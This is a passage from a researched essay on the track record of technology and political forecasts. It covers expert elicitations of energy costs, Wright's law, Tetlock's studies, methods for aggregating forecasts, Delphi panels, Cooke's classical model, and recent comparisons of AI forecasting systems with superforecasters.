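Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, but the figures don't support this for expert opinion. After the removal of extreme errors, the experts scored 17%, against the 21% Mullins gives for guessing. Each guess picks a horizon at random from 1 to 36 years, for an event that is certain to happen within 59 years. The 30% rule gives the average guess a window of about 11 years, so about a fifth of guesses succeed. The statistical test checked only whether each method was worse than guessing, so although it didn't show that the experts were worse, it isn't evidence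 that they were better.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, was not convinced by this baseline. It does not account for how difficult the questions were. For example, a steadily growing population will eventually pass a given figure, but human hibernation may never become possible.

Two other findings favor trends over expert opinion. The Tauri Group's earlier work, on a different set of documents, also found quantitative methods the most accurate. Mullins also cites research by Carbone and colleagues in which accuracy fell when experts reviewed and altered quantitative forecasts. So it makes sense to start from a trend when a good one exists. But forecasters often turn to experts because there is no measured trend, and the table shows no other method that did better on those questions. A fairer test would compare expert forecasts with trend forecasts of the same quantity, which is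 possible for the cost of energy technologies.

### How far ahead, and how early or late

The two studies by the same firm seem to disagree about whether longer-range forecasts come true less often. In the Tauri Group's data, the success rate fell from about 38% to 14% for forecasts of more than ten years. Mullins found almost no difference in success rate between forecasts of ten years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (36%).

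Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so accuracy could still fall during the first decade and then level off. But that pattern wouldn't explain why long-range technology forecasts succeeded 14% of the time in one study and 37% in the other under the same 30% rule. Open Philanthropy chose the documents for the later study partly for their analytical rigour, which may have raised its success rate. Changing the documents made more difference than adding ten or 20 years to the horizon.

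The 30% rule also hides part of the effect of the horizon, because it allows a window six years wide for a ten-year forecast and 18 years wide for a 30-year one. If forecasters missed by the same number of years at every horizon, the longer forecasts would succeed more often. The flat success rate therefore suggests that errors grew with the horizon. Someone who needs a date accurate to within three years should expect a 30-year forecast to be less reliable than a ten-year one.

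Similarly, Kurzweil's predictions did much worse at 20 years than at ten. This is weak evidence, because the two gradings covered different predictions and used different volunteers.

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both report that events arrived earlier than forecast about as often as they arrived later. This comparison covers only events that arrived, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis had no arrival date. Some of those were wrong about a quantity, such as economic growth, and can't be called late. But a technology that still hasn't appeared years after its predicted date is either late or never coming. If we include such cases, technology forecasters probably expected things too early more often than too late.

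The experts in the RAND report were too pessimistic about when some events would happen and too optimistic about others. Nearly all of the expert forecasts in Mullins's data came from that report. The 19 events with a usable arrival date happened an average of about six years earlier than predicted, but most of the other events hadn't happened by 2018.

### Computing, other fields and the effects of technology

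Three of the studies found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other technologies. Albright's figure for computing was 80%. Fye and colleagues found the same pattern for computers and robotics, although they couldn't explain why from their data. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts were much more accurate for technologies that gather or process information than for those that act physically on a target, and the difference was statistically significant.

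Albright's result would be weak evidence by itself. The 100 forecasts covered nine fields, with an average of about 11 per field. Suppose computing and communication had exactly 11 forecasts and nine succeeded. If the 45 successes had been spread at random across the 100 forecasts, a given field of 11 would have at least nine successes about 1% of the time, and at least one of nine such fields would about 9% of the time. The result deserves more weight because other researchers found a similar pattern in other forecasts.

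Albright attributes the accuracy of the computing forecasts to trends already visible in 1967. Computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for years, and they continued to do so for the rest of the century. A forecaster only needed to know that engineers would probably keep making better chips, without knowing how they would do it, while forecasts about hibernation had no similar trend to build on.

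Forecasters can identify a trend correctly and still mispredict how people will use the technology. Kurzweil relied heavily on the growth of computing power, but he wrongly expected virtual reality to be widespread and computers to disappear as separate objects by about 2010. Patrick Dixon correctly saw in 1998 that phone lines were getting cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005.

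Outside technology, economic forecasts did worst in Mullins's study, with 17 successes out of 91 (19%), while population forecasts did best, with 56 out of 135 (41%). The economy may be harder to predict, but just over half of the economic forecasts came from games and scenarios, which also did poorly in other fields. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the method.

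Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Arb's scores give a rough estimate of the difference. The three writers were right in 51% (110 of 216) of their predictions about what technology would be able to do and 35% (61 of 173) of their predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. These rates exclude ambiguous cases, and counting those as wrong narrows the gap from 16 percentage points to 12.

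Each writer was right more often about capabilities than about effects. Asimov got 73% of capabilities and 32% of effects right, Clarke 51% and 40%, and Heinlein 41% and 19%. Clarke made most of the predictions, so the combined figures mainly reflect his record, and Asimov's 73% rests on only 15 cases. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal historical survey, similarly found that past futurists were fairly good at judging what would be feasible but often too optimistic about timing, and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences.

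Predictions about a technology's effects should come true less often than predictions about its capabilities, because a prediction about effects usually depends on one about capability. Someone who correctly predicts video calls still has to predict whether people will want to be seen, what the calls will cost and whether employers will let staff work from home. If a forecaster is right about a capability half the time, and about its effects in 70% of those cases, only 35% of the predictions about effects will come true for the reasons given.

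### What a hit rate leaves out

Hardly any of these forecasters gave probabilities, so their hit rates can't show whether they were well calibrated. Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind their 100 forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance, but their separate list of 25 "less likely" possibilities suggests more confidence. They would accept even bets on those, give or take a factor of five. This implies probabilities from 17% to 83%, so the innovations on the main list should have been more than 83% likely. Only about 45% of the main list was judged accurate, and Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. For comparison, untrained people answering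 general knowledge questions are typically right 70% to 80% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure.

Karnofsky is more hopeful about the same 45%. He argues that forecasters can be badly overconfident and still say useful things, because a 40% to 50% hit rate on surprising predictions is worth having. This is right if the predictions were surprising. Kahn and Wiener's 45% is excellent if informed people in 1967 would have given the average innovation on the list a 10% chance, but worse than common opinion if they would have given it 60%. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody polled other experts on the same list at the time, so we can't tell which is closer.

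A hit rate also leaves out developments the forecasters didn't mention, and it counts every success equally. Suppose again that 11 of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were about computing and communication and that nine of those counted as hits. If the book had left out that field, its hit rate would have fallen only from 45% to 40%, but it would have missed the most important technology of the next 33 years.

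## Expert forecasts of the cost of energy technologies

Mullins's expert forecasts and trend forecasts covered different questions, so comparing them was not quite fair. Energy costs allow a better comparison. Since about 2007, researchers have asked engineers, academics and industry analysts what solar panels, wind farms and reactors will cost years ahead, and how sure they are. Some of those costs are now known, so the experts' forecasts can be compared with a simple formula's forecasts of the same costs.

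### How an elicitation works

The researchers first define a quantity clearly enough that everyone could later agree on its value. For power plants they often use the levelised cost of energy, which is the total cost of building and running a plant divided by all the electricity it produces. Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues explain in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies* that researchers also set a target year and usually tell the experts what level of government research spending to assume. Otherwise each expert would have to guess future budgets as well as future technology.

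The studies in their review used 18 experts on average, and as few as three. The gain in precision from adding experts shrinks quickly after the first three or four, because people who work on a new technology have mostly read the same papers and seen the same prototypes, so they tend to make the same mistakes. An expert from another country or sector adds more than a second one from the same laboratory.

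Like software developers, energy experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Interviewers warn them about this and about anchoring, or staying too close to the first number they see. Some interviewers ask experts to imagine extreme outcomes, such as very cheap solar power, before giving a best guess. Many also split the cost into parts that are easier to judge.

The expert then gives a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, such as 4, 6 and 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or the interviewer names a cost and asks how likely the technology is to reach it. Experts tend to be more overconfident when asked for percentiles, but a named cost can anchor their answers. Only 18% of the studies used both kinds of question, because asking both takes more of the experts' time.

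Different ways of combining experts' answers can give very different ranges. Suppose one expert's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 4, 5 and 6 cents, and another's are 8, 10 and 12. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 6 to 9 cents, which excludes both experts' best guesses. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a range of about 4.3 to 11.3 cents, if each expert's uncertainty follows a normal distribution. Verdolini and colleagues found no consensus on the best method, though a simple average of probabilities does quite well. Some researchers prefer to show policymakers every expert's answer, and others weight the experts by their performance on test questions.

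### The wind surveys of 2015 and 2020

The largest of these studies is a 2015 survey of 163 wind experts, led by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The experts' median forecasts were that the cost of wind energy would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030 and by 35% to 41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm (Berkeley Lab, 2016).

Wind energy costs fell much faster than experts had forecast. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) estimate that costs fell by 28% to 36% for onshore wind and 28% to 49% for offshore wind between 2014 and 2019. In those five years, costs fell about as much as experts had expected them to fall in 15. They even fell below the experts' low-cost scenario, which was supposed to have only a 10% chance of happening.

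Even a well-calibrated group would see such an outcome one time in ten, and onshore and offshore wind share so many causes that they hardly count as two separate misses. But the experts also underestimated how quickly turbines would grow, even though they had correctly named larger turbines as the main way to lower costs. By 2019, 31% of the way through the forecast period, turbines had already achieved 44% to 48% of the growth in capacity expected by 2030.

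Part of the error came from falls in interest rates and steel prices, which the survey had told experts to ignore. Wiser and colleagues estimate that these falls account for perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind, a small part of the gap. The survey itself may have caused some of the error, because it supplied a default figure for the 2014 cost, which most respondents accepted.

The experts who came closest had given lower costs and wider ranges. This finding is of limited use, since optimists will always look best after costs have fallen sharply. A more informative finding is that experts with broad knowledge of the onshore industry forecast better than those with specialist knowledge of components, while the type of organisation an expert worked for made no difference.

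For the 2020 survey, Wiser and colleagues required every respondent to supply a starting cost. They invited 645 experts, and 140 replied. The median forecasts were that costs would fall by 37% to 49% by 2050. These percentages were roughly the same as five years earlier, but the starting costs were much lower, so the expected cost of onshore wind in 2050 was 43% lower than in the first survey.

Wind costs rose after 2021 as interest rates and material prices went up. The second survey had also told its respondents to ignore these factors, so the increases don't directly count against it. Savings from cheap steel and credit before 2020 have to be excluded too when judging its accuracy. Buyers of wind farms still face changes in interest rates and material prices, so a planner using the survey would need to add a separate allowance for them.

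### Wright's law

The main rival to asking experts is Wright's law, named after the author of a 1936 study of aircraft production. It holds that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting cumulative production)^ω

fall per doubling = 1 − 2^ω

The exponent ω is negative if costs fall with experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated it at −0.380 for solar panels, so the price fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production rises eightfold, or three doublings, the price of a $100 panel should fall to $100 × 0.768³, or $45.

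In the data, cumulative solar production grew by about 37% a year, so three doublings took six and a half years. The price fell by an average of 11.4% a year, and extending that trend for six and a half years also gives $45. The two methods always agree when production grows steadily. If growth slowed so that production doubled only one and a half times in that period, Wright's law would give $67, while the time trend would still give $45.

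Wright's law is therefore the more useful method for a government that wants to know what subsidising production would achieve, provided that production itself lowers costs. Some of the causation may run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

To test both methods, Lafond and colleagues used six years of a technology's costs to forecast its costs in every later year for which they had data, then moved the starting point and repeated the test. Across 51 technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend, even though they supplied it with the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

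The simplest version of their model gives the typical error of the time trend:

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past annual changes used to estimate the trend, and K measures how much those changes vary. The error is in logarithms. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. For solar panels K is 0.153, so a ten-year forecast based on 40 annual changes has a typical error of 0.54, or a factor of 1.7 in either direction. A $100 panel should cost about $30 after ten years, with a two-in-three chance of costing between $17 and $51. With only five annual changes, the factor is 2.3.

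Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a fuller version of this formula on 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* and found that it described the forecast errors well. An expert who gives a much narrower range than the formula does for solar prices ten years ahead therefore needs a good reason.

Both tests have a serious limitation, however, because they used only technologies that had improved significantly. They measure how well a formula predicts the speed of progress in such technologies, but provide little evidence about a technology whose costs might not fall at all.

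### Experts against the formulas

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of expert and statistical forecasts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They used four statistical methods, based on Wright's law or a time trend, to generate forecasts from several past starting years, then compared these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen (*How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service).

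The statistical methods' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The statistical medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the comparison. But both the experts' medians and the statistical medians were too high for five of the six technologies.

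The longest of these forecasts looked only ten years ahead. The six technologies also provide fewer than six independent cases, since two are types of wind farm, two are types of electrolysis cell, and all six went through the same decade of climate policy. Meng and colleagues suggest that such policies changed the whole energy sector in ways that experts did not anticipate and past data did not indicate. The result is good evidence that experts were overconfident, but weaker evidence that forecasts of energy costs will generally be too high.

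Wright's law would have badly underestimated the fall in onshore wind costs from 2014 to 2019. Costs had historically fallen by 10% to 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Over those five years cumulative capacity grew by roughly two thirds, or three quarters of a doubling, so the law would have predicted a fall of 8% to 15%, at best about half the actual fall. Offshore wind costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extrapolation would probably have predicted a further rise. The experts correctly expected a fall, though they badly underestimated its speed.

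Expert forecasts were even less accurate for batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 forecasts about electric trucks, in which battery pack prices fall to about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a level they reached in 2024. The paper's preferred learning curve, in which prices fall 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, gives $27 by 2050.

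That forecast itself depends on a judgement about when growth will slow, because Wright's law doesn't predict this. Going from $100 to $27 takes only four doublings, or about six years at the 60% annual growth reported in the paper, so the price should reach $27 around 2030. The 2050 figure makes sense only if growth slows a great deal.

Experts may avoid predicting steep cost falls partly for social reasons. The energy researcher Gambhir told Quartz that they risk "getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. *Clean technology cost projections*, from 2025, still describes many published projections as overly pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

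### Nuclear power and mass production

Nuclear power costs, by contrast, mostly rose in the historical figures that Verdolini and colleagues used for comparison. A forecast that assumed reactors would get cheaper with each doubling would have been wrong about the direction of change. Fitting the formula to the historical record gives a positive exponent, which is a reasonable warning for a budget but an implausible explanation of how engineers learn.

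In the elicitations that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed, the median expert forecast was that nuclear costs in 2030 would be close to their 2010 average. For solar power, the experts expected costs to fall at about their long-run rate, just as prices began to fall much faster. In both cases, they forecast less change than extrapolating the recent trend would have.

A popular explanation for the difference is that costs fall quickly for small units made in large numbers and rise for large projects built one at a time. A solar factory can change its process and see the result within weeks, and a bad batch costs little. A reactor takes years to build, often with a new crew on a new site, so builders learn from it slowly, and what they learn may not apply to the next one.

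The estimates in Lafond and colleagues' data allow a rough test. The table converts them from logarithms into percentages.

| Technology | Cost fall per doubling | Annual growth in cumulative production | Cost fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 79% | 39% |
| Memory chips | 38% | 89% | 36% |
| Solar panels | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Polyester fibre | 28% | 31% | 11% |
| Black-and-white televisions | 23% | 14% | 6% |
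| Geothermal electricity | 47% | 5% | 5% |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 43% | 4% |

Chips fit the explanation very well. But the cost of geothermal plants, which are large and tied to their sites, falls more with each doubling of cumulative production than the cost of solar panels does. The geothermal figure is probably too high, because the method used to fill in missing early production overstates the fall for products that grow slowly. The main difference between the two is how long a doubling takes, about 13 years for geothermal and just over two for solar. Much of the advantage of mass production may be that experience accumulates faster.

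Wind turbine deployment grew quickly, but turbine prices still fell the least per doubling of deployment. This is partly because the price of a turbine doesn't reflect the extra electricity that larger turbines produce per unit of capacity. Wiser and colleagues estimate that forecasts focused on construction costs capture at most about 45% of the possible savings in the cost of wind energy.

Small size doesn't seem to be essential, since offshore turbines roughly doubled in capacity between 2014 and 2019 while their electricity got much cheaper. Repetition may matter more. Regulation is a plausible competing explanation for nuclear power's costs, since trouble with regulators was the best predictor of cost growth in Merrow's later study of very large projects.

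Repetition also explains why Wright's law can stop holding for a mass-produced product. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the example of Ford's Model T, whose cost followed the law closely until Ford replaced it with better and more expensive cars. A forecaster in the last years of the Model T could not have predicted that change from the cost curve without also knowing Ford's plans.

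If the type of technology matters this much, experts may be more useful for describing a technology than for predicting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much builders must customise it, and the researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

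This result is promising for new technologies, which have no cost history to extrapolate. But the test was easy, because wide ranges overlap with most outcomes and the researchers already knew how all three technologies had turned out. A small modular reactor would be a harder case. Its designers want to build it in a factory, like a wind turbine, but an expert would have to judge how much of the work will actually be done there.

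## Choosing and combining the experts on a panel

Formulas such as Wright's law need a cost history, so they can't be used for a technology that nobody has built yet. A panel of experts can still give a forecast, but the organiser has to decide whom to ask, whether to let them confer, and how to combine their answers into one number. Most research on how these choices affect accuracy has used questions that resolved within about a year.

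### Tetlock's political experts

Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, including professors, government officials and journalists. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience. A typical question had three possible answers, such as that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and the experts gave each answer a probability.

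Tetlock reports in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually lost to simple formulas that extended the recent past. More sophisticated statistical models did better than these formulas and explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best humans struggled to explain more than 20%, according to a passage from Tetlock's book quoted in *Book review expert political judgment* (2019).

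The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were terrible. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, notes that people who cite Tetlock's book as proof that experts are useless rarely mention this. Some knowledge of politics clearly helped. But experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less, and experts did no better in their own field than outside it.

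Experts' style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock found that "foxes", who drew on many small, sometimes conflicting ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big theory to everything. When an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

The comparison with chance is a little unfair to the experts. All three answers were usually plausible, so the experts got no credit for ruling out absurd outcomes. They also answered quickly, with nothing at stake. But the narrow choice of answers can't explain why they lost to the formulas, which were limited to the same answers.

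Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probabilities of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them assign probabilities to detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% overall and 209% among foxes. Even after the foxes adjusted their figures to total 100%, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. Splitting a question into parts, as many energy researchers do with costs, can therefore make a forecast worse if the parts are vivid scenarios.

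### Forecasts scored 25 years later

Nearly all of those predictions looked five years ahead or less. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored a small set of forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Another 34 did the same in 1997, and also gave probabilities for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table shows the average Brier loss, where lower is better.

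| Forecast | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No change" every time | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Actual frequency of change, every time | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The second baseline is unusually hard to beat because it relies on hindsight. Against it, the nuclear specialists had a skill score of about 0.5 at 25 years, and the non-specialists about 0.2. Specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, compared with 52% from non-specialists, and they gave the other countries lower probabilities than non-specialists did. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders.

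A plausible reason for the difference is that building a nuclear weapon takes years of technical work that specialists can follow, while a border may move because of a war that nobody has planned yet. If so, experts are more useful on long-range questions when the event has slow, visible preconditions.

However, the evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers, and Tetlock and colleagues counted Pakistan and North Korea in both years. When they tested the specialists' lead, they treated 126 combinations of candidate, year and horizon as separate cases, which greatly overstates the amount of independent evidence. They also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the result as coming from easy questions in a calm period of history.

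A single use of a nuclear weapon in combat could have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that this would happen within ten years, and the others gave 13%. It didn't happen, so the specialists scored better. If it had, the specialists' logarithmic loss on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have averaged 3.21, against 2.63 for the others. The two groups gave almost the same probability for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%, so even someone who fully trusted the specialists' record would have learned little by asking them instead of the others.

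### Superforecasters and long horizons

An organiser can also pick people for their record instead of their credentials. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers did this in the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. Each year they put the top 2% of their forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. The superforecasters' accuracy didn't fall back towards the average the next year, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky.

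Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, estimate that recruiting and keeping better forecasters added about 10% to accuracy, training them to avoid common biases another 10%, and having them work in teams or prediction markets 10% more. The formula that combined the forecasts added the most, 35% over a plain average. Superforecasters sometimes get the credit for the formula's results, and *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* includes a correction that replaces "superforecasters" with the project's best aggregation method.

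Nobody knows yet whether superforecasters keep their advantage over decades. The tournament's questions mostly resolved within about a year, and forecasts by people selected in 2012 have not yet run for 25 years. The 1988 and 1997 forecasters weren't chosen for their records, so their results can't be used to test this. Tetlock and colleagues argue that a good record should get some weight, because nobody can be certain that the skill disappears at long range.

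A forecaster's tournament record deserves some weight, but part of the skill probably doesn't carry over to long-range forecasts. Tournament forecasters could revise their probabilities every day as news came in, whereas a panel's forecast for 2045 is usually written down once and not updated. Superforecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress, even over short horizons.

### Mean, median and odds

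Suppose five experts put the probability of an event at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The mean of their estimates is 19.4% and the median is 10%.

A third method averages the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, p ÷ (1 − p), so the five experts' odds are 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.25 and 1.5. The geometric mean multiplies them together and takes the fifth root:

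combined odds = (0.020 × 0.053 × 0.111 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) = 0.135

combined probability = 0.135 ÷ 1.135 = 11.9%

Extreme answers affect the methods differently. If the most sceptical expert says 0.1% instead of 2%, the mean barely changes and the median doesn't change, but the geometric mean of odds drops by nearly half.

| Method | Lowest forecast is 2% | Lowest forecast is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
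| Mean | 19.4% | 19.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.9% | 6.9% |

This sensitivity is useful if the expert has a good reason for saying 0.1%, and harmful if they just mean "very unlikely". A single answer of 0% would make the combined forecast 0%, whatever the other experts said. An organiser should choose the method before seeing the answers, since the choice here can nearly double the forecast.

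The Good Judgment Project's formula also pushed the combined forecast away from 50%, which researchers call extremising. One way to do this is to raise the combined odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the 11.9% above becomes about 5%. The justification is that each expert may have different evidence, and someone who had all of it would be more confident than any of them. If the experts have all read the same papers, extremising only makes the panel more overconfident.

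Tetlock and colleagues compared a simple average of experts' forecasts with a more complex formula for pooling different pieces of evidence. The formula did better at five and ten years, but the simple average was slightly better at 25. They suggest that over 25 years experts disagree mostly because of random error, which averaging removes.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

Averaging helps because one expert's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. If every expert's forecast contains a shared error b and an individual error with standard deviation s, and the individual errors are independent, the typical error of the average of n experts is:

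typical error = √(b² + s²/n)

Suppose experts forecasting the year a technology will arrive share an error of eight years, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of ten years. One expert will typically miss by 12.8 years, the average of five experts by 9.2, the average of 25 by 8.2, and the average of a thousand still by about eight.

Tetlock's hedgehogs show the benefit of averaging. According to Collins, their average forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs made bigger mistakes, but they held opposing theories, so the mistakes tended to cancel out.

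Averaging the forecasts of even 163 respondents in the 2015 wind survey didn't remove their error, because most of them had underestimated how fast costs would fall. Very large crowds can also share a bias. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

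Agreement within a panel can therefore mean either that the evidence is clear or that everyone has made the same assumption. An outsider adds more than another colleague from the same laboratory because the outsider may reduce b in the formula as well as s²/n.

### Delphi panels

Experts who talk to each other can correct mistakes and share information, but they may also defer to whoever is most senior or most stubborn. Meyer and Booker's guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, lists social pressure and groupthink among the biases an organiser should watch for.

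The Delphi method is meant to provide the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Each expert sends a forecast, usually with reasons, to a coordinator, who circulates an anonymous summary, such as the median, the spread and the arguments for unusual answers. The experts can then revise their forecasts. After two or more rounds, the coordinator reports the final median.

When experts see each other's answers, their estimates tend to converge, which can look like progress even if accuracy hasn't improved. Suppose five experts expect a technology in 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050 and 2080, and the last one moves to 2055 after seeing the other answers. The range shrinks from 45 years to 20, but the median is still 2045. If that expert had noticed a real obstacle, the panel has lost its best information, and a reader who sees only the final round will think the date is much more certain than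 it is.

There is some evidence that feedback improves accuracy as well as agreement. Forecasting research that Collins summarises found that Delphi can improve on a plain average, and the Good Judgment Project's teams did better than people working alone. But those teams argued openly and soon learned which of their forecasts were right, whereas a Delphi panel forecasting for 2050 gets feedback only from its own members.

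The expert forecasts in Mullins's data did no better than random guesses, and nearly all of them came from the best-known long-range Delphi study, a 1964 RAND report. This doesn't show that the Delphi method made the forecasts less accurate, because Mullins had no similar panel that answered the same questions without it. A coordinator who keeps the first-round answers can check whether the extra rounds improved accuracy by comparing both first and final answers with what eventually happens.

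### Cooke's classical model

An organiser can test experts and give more weight to those who do well, instead of counting them all equally. The best-known method is the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that experts first answer "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. The experts aren't expected to know the exact figures. They give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each, as they do for the real question.

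Two scores determine an expert's weight. The calibration score compares where the true answers fell with where they should have fallen. For a perfectly calibrated expert, on average 5% of the answers lie below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above. The mismatch is:

D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the expected share in each of the four intervals and sᵢ is the observed share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Statisticians approximate it by comparing 2 × N × D with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions. The table gives an invented example with 20 seed questions.

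| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

Expert B's ranges caught 12 of the 20 answers (60%), much like those of the overconfident software professionals.

Experts who give narrower ranges get higher information scores. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and organisers can drop anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Even if B's information score is twice A's, B gets only about 1% of the total weight. Precision therefore affects the weights mainly among experts who are already well calibrated.

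Luck has a large effect on these weights. Perfectly calibrated experts get calibration scores spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If two such experts have equal information scores, one will get at least three times the other's weight about a third of the time.

According to Hanea and Nane, equal weights often do as well as performance weights for the central estimate, but performance weights describe uncertainty better. This fits the pattern in software estimates. Performance weights are fitted to the seed questions, so judging them on the same questions would favour them. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the seed questions and scoring the panel on the rest.

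The most serious objection is that experts who do well on seed questions may not do well on long-range forecasts. Cross-validation can't answer it, because the held-back questions are also seed questions. In Hanea and Nane's example, experts are weighted for a forecast about 2030 by how well they estimate the share of European children unvaccinated in 2015–2018, just before the official figures come out. Hanea and Nane count this as the best kind of seed question because the subject is the same. Yet it tests knowledge of the recent past, and someone who follows vaccination statistics closely may have no idea what parents will think of vaccines in 11 years' time.

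Hanea and Nane acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. They also cite two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. For a long-range panel, seed questions are most useful for finding people whose ranges are much too narrow, and are a weaker basis for giving one person most of the weight on a question about 2045.

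### AI systems as forecasters

The forecasters on a panel can now be AI systems as well as people. In October 2025 superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language models. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen in one to two. In July 2026 several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that includes questions about economic data, conflicts and one-off events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

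A separate contest gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so including the weaker systems lowered the team's score far more than the extra averaging raised it.

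de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes the improvement largely to research capacity. In half an hour a system can do analysis that would take a person a week, so it can look up how often similar events have happened instead of relying on a hunch.

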